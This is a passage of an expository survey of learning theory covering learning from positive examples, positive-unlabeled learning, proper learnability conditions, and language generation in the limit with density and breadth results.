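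The theorem also implies that the union of two learnable classes over a finite domain is learnable, which is not always true in Gold's model. The learner runs the schemes of both classes, discards any closure that does not contain the whole sample, and outputs the intersection of the rest. The closure from the target's own class always remains and lies inside the target, so the intersection does too.

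### Between PAC learning and learning without queries

Every class learnable in Valiant's model is also PAC learnable. To see this for Boolean vectors, suppose the class shatters a set B. For each subset of B, some target contains that subset and no other point of B. If the learner certifies the subset and takes the closure, it recovers exactly that subset within B, so different subsets produce different records of questions and answers. Since there are at most 2^((n+1)(q+1)) records, B has at most (n + 1)(q + 1) points, and the VC dimension is polynomial in n.

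The converse is false. Consider the class containing the set of all Boolean vectors of length n and every set that lacks exactly one of them. A PAC learner can answer "all vectors" until it sees a negative example, which identifies the missing vector. In Valiant's model, if the target is the full set, every query gets the answer yes, and any vector the learner has not queried could still be the missing one. Confirming that no vector is missing therefore takes 2ⁿ queries, which is more than a million for 20 variables.

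Membership queries make some classes learnable. If the target is an "or" of unnegated variables, the learner can identify it exactly with n queries, one for each of the n variables. For each variable, the learner asks about the vector in which only that variable is 1, and the answer shows whether the variable is in the formula.

The black and white numbers are also unlearnable without queries if they include all the integers. Here the learner needs examples as well, because no fixed number of queries can locate i among infinitely many integers. With 1,000 examples, the learner can use ten queries about black numbers to find which two neighboring numbers in its sample i lies between. One more query, about the white copy of the upper number, shows whether i is that number. If it isn't, the learner accepts all white numbers outside the gap and all black numbers from the gap's upper end upward.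 It misses only items whose numbers fall in the gap, and these are probably rare because none of the examples fell there.

The table compares the three models for classes over infinite domains.

| Class | VC dimension | PAC | Valiant's model with queries | Valiant's model without queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | yes | yes | no |
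| The sets Hᵢ of white and black integers | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| All integers, and every set that lacks exactly one | 1 | yes | no | no |
| All finite sets of integers | infinite | no | no | no |

### Learning a half-plane with triangles

Without queries, a learner of half-planes can safely accept only the polygon around its examples, which fails on a circle. Hanneke and colleagues use queries to replace it with a larger and simpler shape:

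1. The learner draws the smallest convex polygon that contains all the examples.
2. At each corner, it extends the two edges that meet there to form a wedge around the polygon. It closes the wedge with a third line on the far side of the polygon, which makes a triangle.
3. It asks whether the three corners of the triangle belong to the target, and outputs the first triangle for which all three answers are yes.

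Suppose the target is the half-plane of points with height at least 1/2, and the polygon is a tilted square with corners (2, 1), (4, 2), (3, 4) and (1, 3).

| Corner of the square | Corners of its triangle | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1), (6, 3), (0, 5) | yes, yes, yes |
| (4, 2) | (4, 2), (0, 0), (2, 6) | yes, no, yes |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4), (5, 0), (−1, 2) | yes, no, yes |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3), (5, 5), (3, −1) | yes, yes, no |

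At least one triangle always passes. If the target's boundary line slides towards the polygon without turning, it first touches the polygon at a corner, here (2, 1). Both edges from that corner lead away from the line, which puts the whole wedge, and therefore the triangle, inside the half-plane.

A triangle that passes has no false positives, because a half-plane that contains three points contains the whole triangle between them. The triangle also contains every example. Triangles have a VC dimension of 7, so the number of examples needed depends only on ε and δ, not on how many corners the polygon has. On the circle, the triangle misses parts of at most three of the arcs between neighboring examples, while the polygon misses all of them. With 1,000 evenly spaced examples, the triangle misses at most 0.3% of the circle.

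### Higher dimensions and the Boolean cube

In n dimensions, a *halfspace* is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The learner uses simplices, which are the n-dimensional counterparts of triangles and have n + 1 corners. Many faces of the sample's convex hull can meet at a single corner, so the learner has to consider every suitable set of n of these faces. The number of candidate simplices can grow exponentially with n, and asking about all their corners would take too many queries. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this with a method by Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan, which infers the answers for a large set of points from relatively few queries.

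Up to constant factors, the learner uses (n² log n · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples and n³ log³ n · log(1/(εδ)) queries. The best known lower bound is only about n/9 examples or queries, so the optimal numbers are unknown. Some examples are necessary, because Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis proved that queries alone can learn only finite classes.

Halfspaces become unlearnable if the points, including those the learner may ask about, are restricted to Boolean vectors. These vectors are the corners of a cube, and a hyperplane can separate any one corner from all the others. The class therefore contains the set of all vectors and every set that lacks exactly one, so confirming that the target is the full set takes 2ⁿ questions, one for each vector. In the unrestricted space, the learner can also ask about points outside the cube, where vertices of its simplices may lie.

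### A faster algorithm and the infinite case

The simplex method lists all the candidates, which takes too long in high dimensions. Hanneke and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. A result in Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, appears to imply that one does. Their paper concerns a different problem, in which a classifier may decline to label unfamiliar points, and it doesn't discuss Valiant's model.

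Their algorithm first transforms the space so that a reasonable share of the examples lies well away from the boundary. It then estimates the direction of the boundary by asking about random points, and labels only points far enough from the estimated boundary to be safe. It repeats these steps on the examples it has not yet labeled. With high probability, every label it gives is correct, and it leaves at most a share ε of new examples unlabeled. If all the examples are positive, a learner can therefore meet Valiant's requirements by accepting exactly the points the algorithm labels positive.

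For infinite domains in general, nobody has found an exact condition for learnability with queries. A finite VC dimension is necessary but not sufficient, and a finite one-centered star number is sufficient but not necessary. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) notes that the theory of such queries is much less developed for infinite classes than for finite ones.

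The proof for finite domains fails on infinite ones because it counts the possible records of questions and answers, which are then infinite in number. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a class whose items are the positive whole numbers and one tag for each finite set of them. Each set in the class consists of the tag for some finite set A and every number except one number x outside A. The class has a VC dimension of only 2. But if the learner asks about the tag for A and the answer is yes, the numbers in the closure are exactly those in A. After a single question, the numbers in the output can therefore form any finite set. The possible outputs then have infinite VC dimension, so an output that contains the whole sample is no longer guaranteed to contain most new examples.

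## Learning from positive samples when false positives are allowed

Valiant ruled out false positives partly because nobody can say how non-elephants are distributed. In other applications, the negatives have a natural distribution. For example, a hospital may have records of patients with a confirmed disease and want a program to screen everyone who comes in. The program would still be useful if it raised a few false alarms.

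In the *two-sided* version of the problem, an unknown distribution D covers both positive and negative items. The learner sees only random draws from the positive part of D, but its error is the probability that its hypothesis misclassifies a new item drawn from the whole of D, so false positives and false negatives both count. As in Valiant's model, one sample size must keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target and every D.

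### Learners that may answer from outside the class

Allowing false positives does not change which classes an improper learner can learn. Ben-David and colleagues credit Gereb-Graus's 1989 thesis with the theorem that a class is learnable in the two-sided model exactly when its intersection closure has finite VC dimension. This is the same condition as in Valiant's model without queries, so half-planes remain unlearnable, and the same closure rule works for classes that meet the condition.

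Tolerating a small error doesn't help because a single negative item can have half the probability under D. Suppose again that the class contains the set of all integers and every set missing exactly one integer. If the target is the full set, D is uniform over a million integers, and the learner sees 1,000 examples, it must accept more than 99% of the million to keep its error below 1%.

Now suppose x is one of the million integers, chosen at random, and the target is everything except x. Half of D's weight is on x, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining integers. The positive examples look almost exactly as before, and x is not among them. The learner therefore accepts x about 99% of the time, and whenever it does, it misclassifies about half of the items drawn from D. A larger sample doesn't help, because the adversary can use more integers.

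### Natarajan's conjecture

In ordinary PAC learning, a class that an improper learner can learn can also be learned by a proper one. With positive examples only, this fails even for a class of two sets, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. If every example is 0, an improper learner can safely answer {0}. A proper learner has to answer {0, 1} or {0, 2}, and if it picks the wrong set, the number it wrongly includes may have probability 1/2 under D. Choosing between the two sets at random still gives the wrong one half the time.

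Proper learning without false positives requires the class to contain the closure of every sample. In 1987 Natarajan conjectured that this is also necessary when false positives are allowed. Ben-David and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2026 with the class consisting of {1}, {2} and all sets {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. A sample containing both 1 and 2 and nothing else has closure {1, 2}, which is not in the class.

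The learner below still succeeds. It is a slightly simplified version of theirs.

| Numbers in the sample | Answer |
|---|---|
| some i of 3 or more | {1, 2, i} |
| only 1 | {1} |
| only 2 | {2} |
| both 1 and 2, nothing else | {1, 2, M}, with M picked at random from N numbers, 3 to N + 2 |

The answer always contains the whole sample, so it can miss only numbers that have not appeared. The target has at most three members, and any member that is common among the positives will probably appear in a large sample. False negatives are therefore probably rare.

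The only possible false positive is M. For any k outside the target, the learner picks k with probability at most 1/N, so the expected share of D that it wrongly accepts is

Σ P(M = k) · D(k) ≤ (1/N) · Σ D(k) ≤ 1/N,

where both sums run over the numbers outside the target. With N = 40,000, this is at most 0.0025%. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 200 times its average with probability at most 1/200, so the learner wrongly accepts more than 0.5% of D with probability at most 0.5%. An adversary can put half of D on the number 17, but the learner picks 17 only once in 40,000 tries.

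The class is therefore properly learnable, although it lacks the closure {1, 2}.

### Uniform exterior separability

Ben-David and colleagues found the exact condition that makes such guessing possible, called *uniform exterior separability*. A class meets it if, for every η > 0, there is a single number M(η) that works for every finite, nonempty sample that fits some set in the class. The number works for a sample if there is a list of M(η) sets from the class, possibly with repetitions, that all contain the sample, and no item outside the sample's closure belongs to more than a fraction η of them.

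For the sample {1, 2} and η = 1%, the list {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, …, {1, 2, 102} works, because each number from 3 up belongs to at most one of the 100 sets. The class containing only {0, 1} and {0, 2} fails the condition, because in any list made from these two sets, either 1 or 2 belongs to at least half of the entries.

A class with VC dimension 1 can also fail. Suppose each set in the class consists of 1, 2 and every number from some a upward, with a at least 3. The closure of {1, 2} is {1, 2}, but the sets in any finite list all share some number greater than 2.

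A class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it has finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability. In the proof that these conditions are sufficient, the learner picks a random set from the list for its sample. Every set on the list contains the whole sample, so finite VC dimension limits the false negatives, as in ordinary PAC learning. Every negative item lies outside the closure, so the learner accepts it with probability at most η, and the expected share of false positives is therefore at most η.

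For the converse, suppose a proper learner succeeds, and fix a sample S.

1. We give the learner random draws from S. For any item x outside the closure, some set in the class contains S but not x. That set could be the target, and x could make up half of D.
2. The draws look the same whichever x the adversary has in mind. The learner must therefore accept every such x with only a small probability, or it would fail for that x.
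3. The learner's random answer thus gives a probability distribution over sets in the class that rarely include any particular outside item. Some answers may not contain all of S, but these are also rare, and we can replace them with any set that does.
4. We draw a list of sets from this distribution. Because the class has finite VC dimension, a list whose length doesn't depend on S is enough to make every outside item rare on the list at the same time.

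The last step uses the *dual class*, in which each item becomes the collection of sets that contain it. If the original class has finite VC dimension, so does the dual class.

The class of sets with the numbers from a upward becomes properly learnable if the sample size may depend on the target. A learner that has seen only 1s and 2s after n examples can answer with 1, 2 and every number from n upward. This answer has no false positives once n reaches a, but no single n is enough for all targets.

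### Learning without coin flips

The learner needs few random choices. Picking M from 65,536 numbers, for instance, takes only 16 coin flips. But some classes can't be learned without randomness. Ben-David and colleagues show this for the class of all pairs {1, a}. If every example is 1, a deterministic learner with a given sample size always names the same pair, say {1, 5}. The adversary can then choose the target {1, 6} and put half of D on 5, which the learner wrongly labels positive.

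For the class of {1}, {2} and the sets {1, 2, i}, a deterministic learner can get its randomness from the data. If a sample of n items contains only 1s and 2s, the learner counts the 1s and uses that count in place of M. In 10,000 draws with 1 and 2 equally likely, no count has a probability above 0.8%.

This doesn't work when one of the two numbers is very rare, because the count is then too predictable, so the learner leaves the rare number out. If it has seen at most √n copies of 1, it answers {2}, even if this contradicts some of its examples.

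Every successful deterministic learner for this class must sometimes output a set that doesn't fit its data. Suppose a positive example is 1 with probability 1/n and 2 otherwise. A sample of n items then contains exactly one 1 with probability at least 36%. A deterministic learner that always fits its data must output a fixed set {1, 2, a} for this sample. The adversary can then choose a different target and put half of D on a. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, if a class is learnable, any rule that outputs a set in the class consistent with the data will learn it.

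| Class | Improper learner | Proper learner with coin flips | Proper, deterministic | Proper, deterministic and always fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2}, …, and all natural numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {1}, {2} and all {1, 2, i} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| All pairs {1, a} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {0, 1} and {0, 2} | yes | no | no | no |
| Half-planes | no | no | no | no |

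Natarajan's condition is correct for *stable* learners, which keep their answer when they receive further examples that fit it. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a stable proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and contains the closure of every sample.

The class of pairs shows that a deterministic proper learner needs the closure of each single example to be in the class. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proves that this requirement, finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability are together sufficient on countable domains. These conditions are not sufficient on very large domains. For one class of VC dimension 2, ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor refute that a deterministic proper learner exists, assuming the axioms are consistent.

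That class contains every single-item set and, for an infinite set A and a countable list of extra items called markers, every set formed by adding one marker to A. If the examples are different members of A, their closure is A, which is not in the class, so a proper learner has to add a marker and vary it from sample to sample. If A is far larger than the set of real numbers, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite subset of A on which the learner always behaves the same way. If it always adds the same marker there, the adversary can put half of D on that marker. If it always answers with a single item, it misses nearly all the positives. For an A of a certain size, ZFC does not settle whether A is large enough for this argument.

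### Knowing how common the items are

The worst-case arguments put a large share of D's probability on one item that the learner knows nothing about. If the learner knows D, it can choose the set with the least probability among those in the class that contain all its examples. For example, take the class of the integers and their one-point deletions, and suppose that 7 has probability one half under D and never appears among the positives. The learner then chooses "everything except 7", because it has only half the probability of the full set.

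This rule works for any class with finite VC dimension. The target also contains all the examples, so the learner's choice h is at most as probable as the target. The probability of a false positive is therefore at most that of a false negative. Finite VC dimension keeps the probability of a false negative below ε, so the total error is below 2ε.

Knowing only the general form of D can also help. If D is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution, possibly in many dimensions), no single item can have half the probability. In 2019, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis assumed a Gaussian D and designed efficient learners for sets whose boundaries are not too large under it. These learners also require the positives to make up at least some fixed, known share of D.

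### Positive and unlabeled examples

Usually nobody knows D, but unlabeled items from it are easy to collect. The hospital can use all its patients' records without knowing which patients have the disease. Learning from positive examples together with such unlabeled items is called *positive-unlabeled* learning, or PU learning. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025), François Denis began the theoretical study of PU learning in 1998 and showed that every PAC learnable class is learnable from positive and unlabeled examples. He treated the unlabeled items as negatives, some of them mislabeled, and used methods that tolerate such errors.

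A more direct rule, which Bing Liu and colleagues analyzed in 2002, is to choose a set in the class that contains all the labeled positives and as few unlabeled items as possible. This is the same as the rule for a known D, except that it uses observed frequencies instead of probabilities. Suppose the target is "everything except 7" and D produces 7 half the time. About 500 of 1,000 unlabeled integers will be 7, but none of 1,000 positives will be, so the learner chooses "everything except 7". If the target is the full set, the learner may wrongly leave out an integer, but only one that is missing from the positives and therefore probably rare.

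For VC dimension d, the rule needs on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε positives and as many unlabeled items. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, proved that this number of positives is nearly optimal. For some targets and distributions, a learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε positives, no matter how many unlabeled items it has.

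The number of unlabeled items the learner needs depends on what Mansouri and Ben-David call the *claw number*. This is the largest h such that, for every m ≥ h, there are m points on which the class realizes every pattern that leaves out exactly h of them. The class of sets that lack at most k integers has claw number k. Half-planes have claw number 1, because a line can cut off any one of m points on a circle but not every pair. If h is at least 1, the learner needs on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε unlabeled items, however many positives it has. The claw number is 0 exactly when the intersection closure has finite VC dimension, in which case the learner needs no unlabeled items.

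### Unlabeled items from the wrong source

Unlabeled items often come from a different source than the items the learner must classify. Lee and colleagues give the example of disease-causing genes, where the positives come from specialized studies and the unlabeled examples may come from all known genes. They therefore let the learner sample from a *reference distribution* R and assume only that D is *smooth* relative to R. In the simplest case, this means that D(S) ≤ R(S)/σ for every set S and some known σ between 0 and 1, so anything rare under R is also rare under D. If half the items in R come from D and the rest from anywhere, σ is 1/2.

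Under this assumption, every class with finite VC dimension d is learnable, including the class of half-planes. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs (d + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)² positive examples and as many reference items.

Picking the set with the fewest reference items is no longer enough, because R may contain many items that never occur in D. Suppose the class consists of half-lines, the positives are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and R is uniform between −2 and 2. Two situations fit these data:

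- D is uniform between −2 and 1, and the target is "at least −1".
- D is uniform between −1 and 2, and the target is "at most 1".

Every half-line is wrong about at least a third of D in one of these situations, so no proper learner can succeed. Lee and colleagues' algorithm applies the rule repeatedly and outputs the intersection of the answers. In the first round, it might choose "at least −1". It then discards the reference items below −1 and applies the rule again. Of the reference items that remain, "at most 1" leaves out a third, so the algorithm chooses it next. The intersection contains the numbers from −1 to 1, which is correct in both situations. In general, the algorithm needs about 1/(σε) rounds.

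This procedure may take too long to run. Lee and colleagues also give a faster method for sets that low-degree polynomials can approximate, but its running time typically grows exponentially with 1/ε.

### Correcting for missing labels

So far, an item's description has determined whether it is positive. In medical data this is often false, because two patients with the same symptoms may not both have the disease. The learner then has to estimate how likely a patient with given symptoms is to be ill.

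Charles Elkan and Keith Noto proposed a simple correction in 2008. They assumed that every positive item has the same probability c of getting a label, and that negative items never get one. An item with description x therefore has a label with probability

P(labeled | x) = c · P(positive | x).

An ordinary classifier can estimate the left-hand side by learning to tell labeled items from unlabeled ones. Dividing its estimate by c gives the probability that the item is positive.

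Suppose doctors have diagnosed a quarter of the patients who have a certain disease, so c = 25%. The learner receives only the numbers of patients and diagnoses.

| Symptoms | Patients | Actually ill | Diagnosed | Share diagnosed | Share divided by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 400 | 100 | 25% | 100% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 80% |
| Mild | 8,600 | 860 | 215 | 2.5% | 10% |

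A classifier that treated undiagnosed patients as healthy would estimate that a patient with moderate symptoms has a 20% chance of being ill, instead of the corrected 80%, and would classify the patient as healthy.

The learner still has to find c. If it knows that everyone with severe symptoms is ill, it can calculate c from the first row, where 100 of the 400 patients have a diagnosis, so c is 25%. Elkan and Noto made the stronger assumption that positive and negative items never have the same description, in which case the classifier's average estimate for labeled items is c. Without an assumption of this kind, the data don't determine c. If c were 50%, half as many patients would be ill in each row, but each row would still have the same number of patients and the same number of diagnoses.

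### When the labeled positives are not a fair sample

The correction assumes that labeled and unlabeled positives have the same distribution of features. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes this as a standard assumption of PU learning, known as *selected completely at random* (SCAR).

Doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases, which breaks the assumption. Suppose they still diagnose 25% of the ill patients with severe symptoms but only 5% of those with moderate symptoms. The moderate group then has 40 diagnoses among 1,000 patients. Dividing this 4% share by 25% gives an estimate of 16%, but 80% of the group are ill.

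*PUe* (2026) weights each labeled item by the inverse of its probability of being labeled. Each of the 40 diagnoses would then count as 20 patients, which gives the correct total of 800. But these probabilities are usually unknown, so *PUe* estimates them with a neural network.

If an item's description does determine whether it is positive, uneven labeling is less harmful. The learner can choose the hypothesis that contains all the labeled positives and the fewest unlabeled items. This rule doesn't use c, so it needs only enough labeled examples of every common kind of positive. Mansouri and Ben-David measure the unevenness with a ratio r. If every relevant set of positives appears among the labeled examples at least r times as often as it would in a fair sample, the learner needs roughly 1/r times as many labeled examples, or about ten times as many when r = 0.1. If r can be zero, all the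 labeled examples could be copies of a single item, and learning may be impossible.

Learning is harder still if some labeled positives are of a kind that never occurs in D. Mistakes about them don't count as errors, so the best set in the class may leave them out, and the learner can't consider only sets that include every labeled positive. Mansouri and Ben-David's algorithm discards labeled positives that have no unlabeled items near them. The algorithm requires a gap between the positives and negatives, and the number of unlabeled items it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Mansouri and Ben-David also show that, without such a gap, the number of examples needed can grow with the square root of the number of possible items, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

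### Knowing the share of positives

Even with a fair sample, a learner may need to know α, the share of positives in D. Suppose all patients have the same symptoms, and either 10% or 90% of them are ill. The labeled and unlabeled examples look the same in both cases. If the learner answers "ill" when only 10% are, its error is 90%, while answering "healthy" would give an error of 10%.

Mansouri and Ben-David prove that when no set in the class is perfect and α is unknown, no learner can guarantee an error below a certain multiple of the best error in the class. The multiple is the ratio of the larger of α and 1 − α to the smaller. It is 9 in this example and 1 when half the items are positive. They also give a learner that comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

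If the learner knows α, it can estimate the error of any hypothesis h without seeing a single negative. Let p be the share of all items that h accepts and m the share of positives that it misses. The false negatives make up αm of all items, and the correctly accepted positives make up α − αm. The false positives are therefore p − α + αm, and the total error is

p − α + 2αm.

For example, if 20% of patients are ill, and h flags 30% of all patients but misses 10% of the ill ones, its error is 0.30 − 0.20 + 2 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 14%. The learner can estimate p, the fraction of items h flags, from the unlabeled items, and m, the fraction of positives it misses, from the labeled positives. It needs about d/ε² unlabeled items and as many labeled positives, up to logarithmic factors, to find a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best in the class.

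### Comparing methods in practice

Researchers have proposed many PU methods since 2015, but have tested them under different conditions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 of them on two collections of photographs and two smaller datasets of letters and digits. They created the PU problems by hiding labels in fully labeled data.

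When the researchers tuned the methods without negative examples, a different method had the highest accuracy in each of four tasks built from the photographs. Some early, simple methods came close to the best.

Many earlier papers had chosen their settings with a validation set that included labeled negatives, which a real PU learner doesn't have. Tuning with these labels can greatly raise a method's accuracy. On one task where half the items were positive, a method called Holistic-PU reached 82% accuracy when Wang and colleagues tuned it with the true labels. When they tuned it with the error formula above, which needs only positive and unlabeled data, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Most of the other methods lost only a few points.

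Wang and colleagues also found that many earlier tests created their data in a way that violates an assumption of some methods, that the unlabeled items are a random sample from D. These tests drew one sample, labeled some of its positives and removed them, which left too few positives among the unlabeled items. Suppose half of 10,000 items are positive and half of the positives get a label. Removing those 2,500 leaves 7,500 items, a third of them positive. A method that takes the proportion to be one half will then estimate its error incorrectly.

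The remedy is to put the labeled positives back among the unlabeled items during training. This raised the accuracy of uPU, a 2015 method based on the error formula, from 80% to 86% on one photograph task, one point below the best result, and from 66% to 77% on a harder task with the same photographs. The change helped in most cases. Dist-PU, a newer method, gained five points on the first task but lost one on the second.

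## Generating new members of the language instead of identifying it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan replaced Gold's goal with a weaker one. The learner still reads a text for an unknown target and gets no feedback, but after each example it outputs a string instead of naming a language. It *generates in the limit* if, from some step on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. Every language in the class must be infinite, because the learner would otherwise run out of new strings.

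Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable class of infinite languages, a single learner generates in the limit from every language in the class, on every text. The result covers the infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages, although no learner can identify either class from text.

Generating new members is easy for some classes. Suppose the target is an infinite arithmetic progression that runs either upwards only or in both directions. After seeing 5 and 8, the learner can safely output 11, 14, 17 and so on, without knowing the step size or whether the progression has a first member. These numbers are in the closure of the sample, because every progression that contains 5 and 8 also contains them. But if the class also allows any finite set of extra numbers in each progression, the closure is just the sample, and any new number the learner outputs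 could be wrong.

### Generating from the last critical language

Let N be the set of all positive whole numbers, and let Fₖ contain every number up to k and every power of 10. For example, F₃ is {1, 2, 3, 10, 100, 1000, …}. The class consists of N, F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, listed in that order. The sets Fₖ form an increasing chain whose union is N, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify this class.

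Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples fails for the same reason as identification by enumeration. The first language that fits is always N, so if the target is F₃, the learner may output 4, 5, 6 and so on, none of which are in F₃.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner chooses more cautiously. It calls a language *critical* if it contains all the examples and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. After t examples, the learner does the following:

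1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards those that lack any of the examples.
2. It finds the critical languages among the rest.
3. It outputs the first unseen string in the last critical language.

The table shows this method when the target is F₃.

| Step | Example | Languages considered | Last critical language | Output | In the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | N | N | 2 | yes |
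| 2 | 2 | N, F₁ | N | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | N, F₁, F₂ | N | 4 | no |
| 4 | 10 | N, F₁, F₂, F₃ | F₃ | 100 | yes |
| 5 | 100 | N, F₁, F₂, F₃, F₄ | F₃ | 1000 | yes |

At step 5, F₄ also fits the examples, but it is not critical because it does not lie inside F₃.

To see why the method always works, let the target be at position z. As in identification by enumeration, the examples eventually rule out every earlier language that does not contain the whole target, so the target becomes critical after finitely many steps and stays critical. By the definition of "critical", every later critical language is a subset of the target. Once the target is critical and t is at least z, the last critical language is therefore the target or a subset of it, and the method can safely generate from either.

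The learner may never identify the target language. Suppose the target is N and the text is 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. From step 2 onwards, the last critical language is always one of the sets Fₖ, and k keeps growing. The learner outputs 10 until 10 appears in the text, then 100, then 1000. Every output is correct, but the learner generates from N itself only at the first step.

### Using only membership tests

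The second step requires deciding whether one infinite language is contained in another, which no program can do in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing the languages on only the first m strings of a fixed ordering. The program increases m until the last language that still looks critical has an unseen member among those m strings, then outputs that member.

This search always ends. As m grows, a language can stop looking critical but cannot start again, so the program's choice can only move towards the start of the list, at most t − 1 times. The language it settles on is infinite, so the program eventually finds an unseen member. That language may not lie inside the target, but once the target itself is critical, every member of the chosen language among the first m strings, including the output, belongs to the target.

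The learner can use the same search to answer prompts. At each step the adversary also supplies the beginning of a string, and the learner must complete it to form a new member of the target language. This works whenever every language in the class contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt, even if no string in the text so far begins with that prompt.

### Full coverage is as hard as identification

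In the example with N as the target, the learner outputs almost only powers of 10. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of valid outputs. They compare the learner's early errors to hallucinations and ask whether a learner could avoid such errors without losing coverage.

Let the learner output, at each step, the set of everything it would generate if the text stopped there. The learner has *exact breadth* if, from some step on, this set contains all the unseen members of the target and nothing outside the target. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, proved that a class has a learner with exact breadth if and only if the class is identifiable in the limit. Identifiability is sufficient because a learner that has identified the target can generate all of it.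 It is also necessary, so no learner has exact breadth for a class that fails Angluin's condition.

Kalavasis and colleagues had earlier proved the negative half for learners whose possible outputs a program can recognize. These learners include any system that produces text one token at a time, even if it calls other programs. The later proof does not need this assumption.

A learner can do slightly more if its set may leave out finitely many members of the target. One example is the class that contains the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. At step n, the learner can output every integer whose absolute value is greater than n. This set misses only finitely many members of the target, and if the target lacks the integer i, the set is free of errors once n reaches the absolute value of i. The learner therefore achieves *approximate breadth* on a class that no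 learner can identify.

The class allows this because it meets a weaker version of Angluin's condition. Each language L must have a finite subset T such that any language in the class that contains T and is a proper subset of L lacks only finitely many members of L. Kalavasis and colleagues note that the regular languages fail even this weaker condition. They also prove that approximate breadth becomes as hard as identification if the learner's set must eventually stop changing. In the example, the set never stops changing because the learner drops two more integers at every step.

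*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proves a similar limitation under a more generous definition. Strings the learner output before the text stopped count towards its total, and it may make finitely many errors afterwards. It still fails on the class containing the set of all integers and every set of the form {−i, −i + 1, −i + 2, …}. An adversary like Gold's lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner's planned output includes only finitely many negative numbers. It then lists −1 and continues until the planned output includes only finitely many numbers below −1, and repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. The result is a text for all the integers, but infinitely often the learner's plan leaves out infinitely many of them.

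Negative examples remove the obstacle, because a learner with an informant can identify any such class by going down the list and guessing the first language consistent with the examples so far. It can then generate the whole target language.

### How much a learner can cover

Full coverage is an extreme demand, so Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, ask instead what share of the target the learner outputs over the whole infinite run. They put the members of the target in a fixed order and take the fraction of the first n that the learner ever outputs. The *lower density* is the largest number c such that, for any value below c, the fraction eventually stays above that value as n grows. For the *upper density*, the fraction only has to exceed each such value for infinitely many n.

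No learner can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows the target. The adversary can always show the earliest member that neither side has yet produced, so it produces at least half of the members before the learner does. Kleinberg and Wei found a learner that generates in the limit and always reaches a lower density of at least 1/8. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* they raised this to 1/2, which is therefore the best possible guarantee for countable classes.

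For the class of N and the sets Fₖ, a simple rule achieves this. Whenever a number other than a power of 10 appears for the first time, the learner outputs the smallest number that neither side has produced. At all other steps it outputs an unseen power of 10. If the target is Fₖ, only the first kind of output can be wrong, and it occurs at most k times, so the learner makes at most k errors. If the target is N, the learner produces the first kind of output after nearly every new number and covers at least half of N in the long run.

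Coverage is less steady if the learner must also name a language inside the target at each step. Kleinberg and Wei give a method that names exactly the target infinitely often. But every successful learner must, on some texts for N, also name sets Fₖ infinitely often, and each of these has density zero in N. A learner that stopped naming them on every text could identify N, and an adversary like Gold's would defeat it. The languages that Kleinberg and Wei's method names can therefore alternate between covering all of N and almost none of it, while the set of all its outputs can still have density 1/2.

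These guarantees also hold when data are missing. If the text shows only an infinite subset of the target with lower density α, a learner can still generate correctly and cover a share of at least α/2 of the target. However, it may no longer be able to name a single language inside the target. Suppose each language contains every positive whole number except one, the target's missing number is odd, and the text shows only even numbers. The learner can't tell which odd number is missing, but it can intersect more and more of the languages. After t steps, the intersection leaves out every unseen number up to t, which eventually includes the missing one.

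A density of 1/2 sets no deadline for producing a given string. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds deadlines and finds strong impossibility results for learners that must eventually stop making errors, but learners that keep making rare errors can achieve meaningful coverage on time. Allowing more errors does not always increase coverage. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), some classes allow generation with finitely many errors but only at zero density, and no error rate raises the density above zero. Such classes must be uncountable, since every countable class allows a density of 1/2.

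### How many examples and errors

A learner can sometimes generate correctly before it can identify the target. If the target is either all strings or all strings of even length, the learner can generate correctly from the start by outputting even-length strings, but no fixed number of examples is always enough for it to identify the target.

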